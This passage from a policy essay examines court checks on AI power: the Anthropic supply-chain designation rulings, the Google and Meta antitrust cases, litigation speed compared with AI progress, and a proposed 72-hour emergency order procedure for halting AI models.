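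Her evidence was mostly about what officials did and when. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. The department's rules assigned that assessment to its intelligence chief, not to Michael, who was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The department also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it. Anthropic had fixed the CDC's problem, which arose because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

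The Washington appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon had designated the company a risk because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforced its restrictions.

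That reading of the statute is reasonable, but the court was less convincing about procedure. It agreed that the department had skipped steps the law required before a designation, but treated the failure as harmless. Lin had refused to excuse similar failures. A judge doesn't need to understand AI to check whether the right official assessed the evidence before the minister decided, so a court that excuses such lapses gives up one of the checks it performs best.

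The split also exposed a weakness in relying on courts, because a government with two laws to choose from "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

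### What the courts preserved

Anthropic lost the Defense Department as a customer but kept access to the rest of the economy. The California injunction still prevents the government from enforcing the wider boycott, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in that case. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent. Losing its cloud suppliers could have hurt the company far more.

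Federal agencies began cutting Anthropic off within hours of Trump's order, and neither Congress nor any competitor stopped them. Judge Lin did so in less than four weeks. But the government also had an interest in working with Anthropic, which might eventually have eased the boycott without a judge. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and some agencies began using it. It is hard to know how much protection the court added, because the injunction was already in force when the talks took place.

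The case is still better evidence than most that courts can restrain a president, since this one controlled the agencies and his party controlled Congress. Like the tariff ruling, the case fits Dahl's view that courts do better against officials than against Congress. Lin also left the government free to end its contracts lawfully, so it gave up little by obeying her.

The Washington ruling could weaken other checks on AI. Its majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions that might stop it from doing something the department considers authorised. Forethought and Cotra recommend training models to refuse illegal orders. By the majority's reasoning, the department could designate a developer that did this a supply-chain risk, because the department would decide which orders were legal. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens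 Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warn that developers may avoid adding safeguards for fear of being designated. Congress could reduce this danger by stating that the government may decline to buy a model because of a disclosed safety restriction, but may not blacklist its maker for that reason alone.

### Google, Meta and monopoly

Competition law is supposed to stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. By the time he chose the remedies in September 2025, many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google.

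Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies now had the money and technology to challenge Google. But he barred exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as its search engine, so that Google could not dominate AI assistants the way it had dominated search. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI developers. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

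The Justice Department originally asked for Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. A sale would have made Google and Anthropic more independent of each other. It might also have left Anthropic with less money to compete, as Anthropic had argued, and separating the companies would not have added a centre of power if Anthropic couldn't survive alone.

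The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency, finding that it had not proved Meta still had a monopoly now that TikTok and YouTube competed for the same users' time. The agency appealed in January 2026.

Boasberg's approach makes sense when competition has already solved the problem, but it is poorly suited to AI if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. While companies keep overtaking one another, nobody can prove a monopoly, and a company that pulled far ahead might be too powerful to restrain by the time a court had the evidence. Competition law also allows a company to become dominant by building a better product, so a developer that used its own AI to outpace everyone else, as in Cotra's scenario, might not break it.

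### How slow is too slow?

The length of task that AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months. The table shows how many times it would double during each case at that pace.

| Case | From filing to decision | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first injunction in California | 17 days | 0.1 |
| Anthropic's appeal-court case in Washington | 6.5 months | 1.6 |
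| Musk v. OpenAI, from the August 2024 filing | 21 months | 5 |
| United States v. Google, to the remedies ruling | 58 months | 15 |
| FTC v. Meta | 59 months | 15 |

AI had therefore changed a great deal between the time Musk sued and the time he lost. Such change matters greatly when a judge has to predict what a model or a market will do next, but less when the dispute is about the past, such as whether a donor attached conditions to a gift.

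Temporary orders can be much faster than judgments, as Anthropic's case shows, but judges don't always grant them. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring before the trial, and the company completed it seven months later. A judge who then found it unlawful would have had to take apart a business that investors had put billions of dollars into. The Washington court also refused Anthropic's emergency request within a month, so a faster court would not have helped.

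### Halting an AI system through a court

If a government must win a court case before it can stop a dangerous AI model, the harm may come before the judgment, but if officials can act alone, they can use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a compromise.

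Under the plan, named senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while judges heard the case quickly, but would lapse if they had not ruled within a fixed period. To keep the order in place, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal. The rules would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

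American law already has a similar procedure for surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The attorney general can authorise it in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. The court can examine secret evidence, though it usually hears only from the government. A hearing on an AI model should be fairer, because the developer would know about the order and could send its own experts.

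A mistaken halt of 72 hours would be expensive but survivable. Anthropic's revenue is roughly $35 billion a year, or about $96 million a day, so stopping all its sales for three days would cost it around $290 million. If the halt continued while the court took six weeks to rule, the cost would rise to about $4 billion. The court's deadline for ruling therefore matters more than the 72-hour limit, but the blueprint doesn't specify that deadline. A law would also have to stop officials from issuing a second order on the same evidence as soon as the first one lapsed.

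Expertise is a harder problem for the courts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in Anthropic's Washington case. She joined the ruling for the government. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind, so unpredictability could not explain why the department had singled out Anthropic.

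Judges can appoint independent experts, and Mehta's remedies include a technical committee to help enforce them. But substantial evidence is a fairly undemanding test in American courts, and judges who don't understand a model will be tempted to accept whatever officials say about it. An emergency court would probably be better at catching an official with a bad motive than one who had honestly misjudged the danger.

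It would still improve on the current situation as described in ARI's blueprint, which claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, a developer has no published standard to hold officials to and no deadline by which officials must justify their decisions. Having to give a judge reasons within 72 hours would discourage officials from ordering halts they could not defend.

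The blueprint offers less protection against a developer's own leaders. It lists five kinds of risk that companies must address, including hacking, manipulation and loss of control, but not executives using a model to gain power. An attempt to do that would probably involve one of the listed risks, which might be enough for a court order. The government would first have to discover the attempt and bring it to court. The blueprint's inspections, whistleblower protections and quarterly reports on automated research would make discovery more likely.
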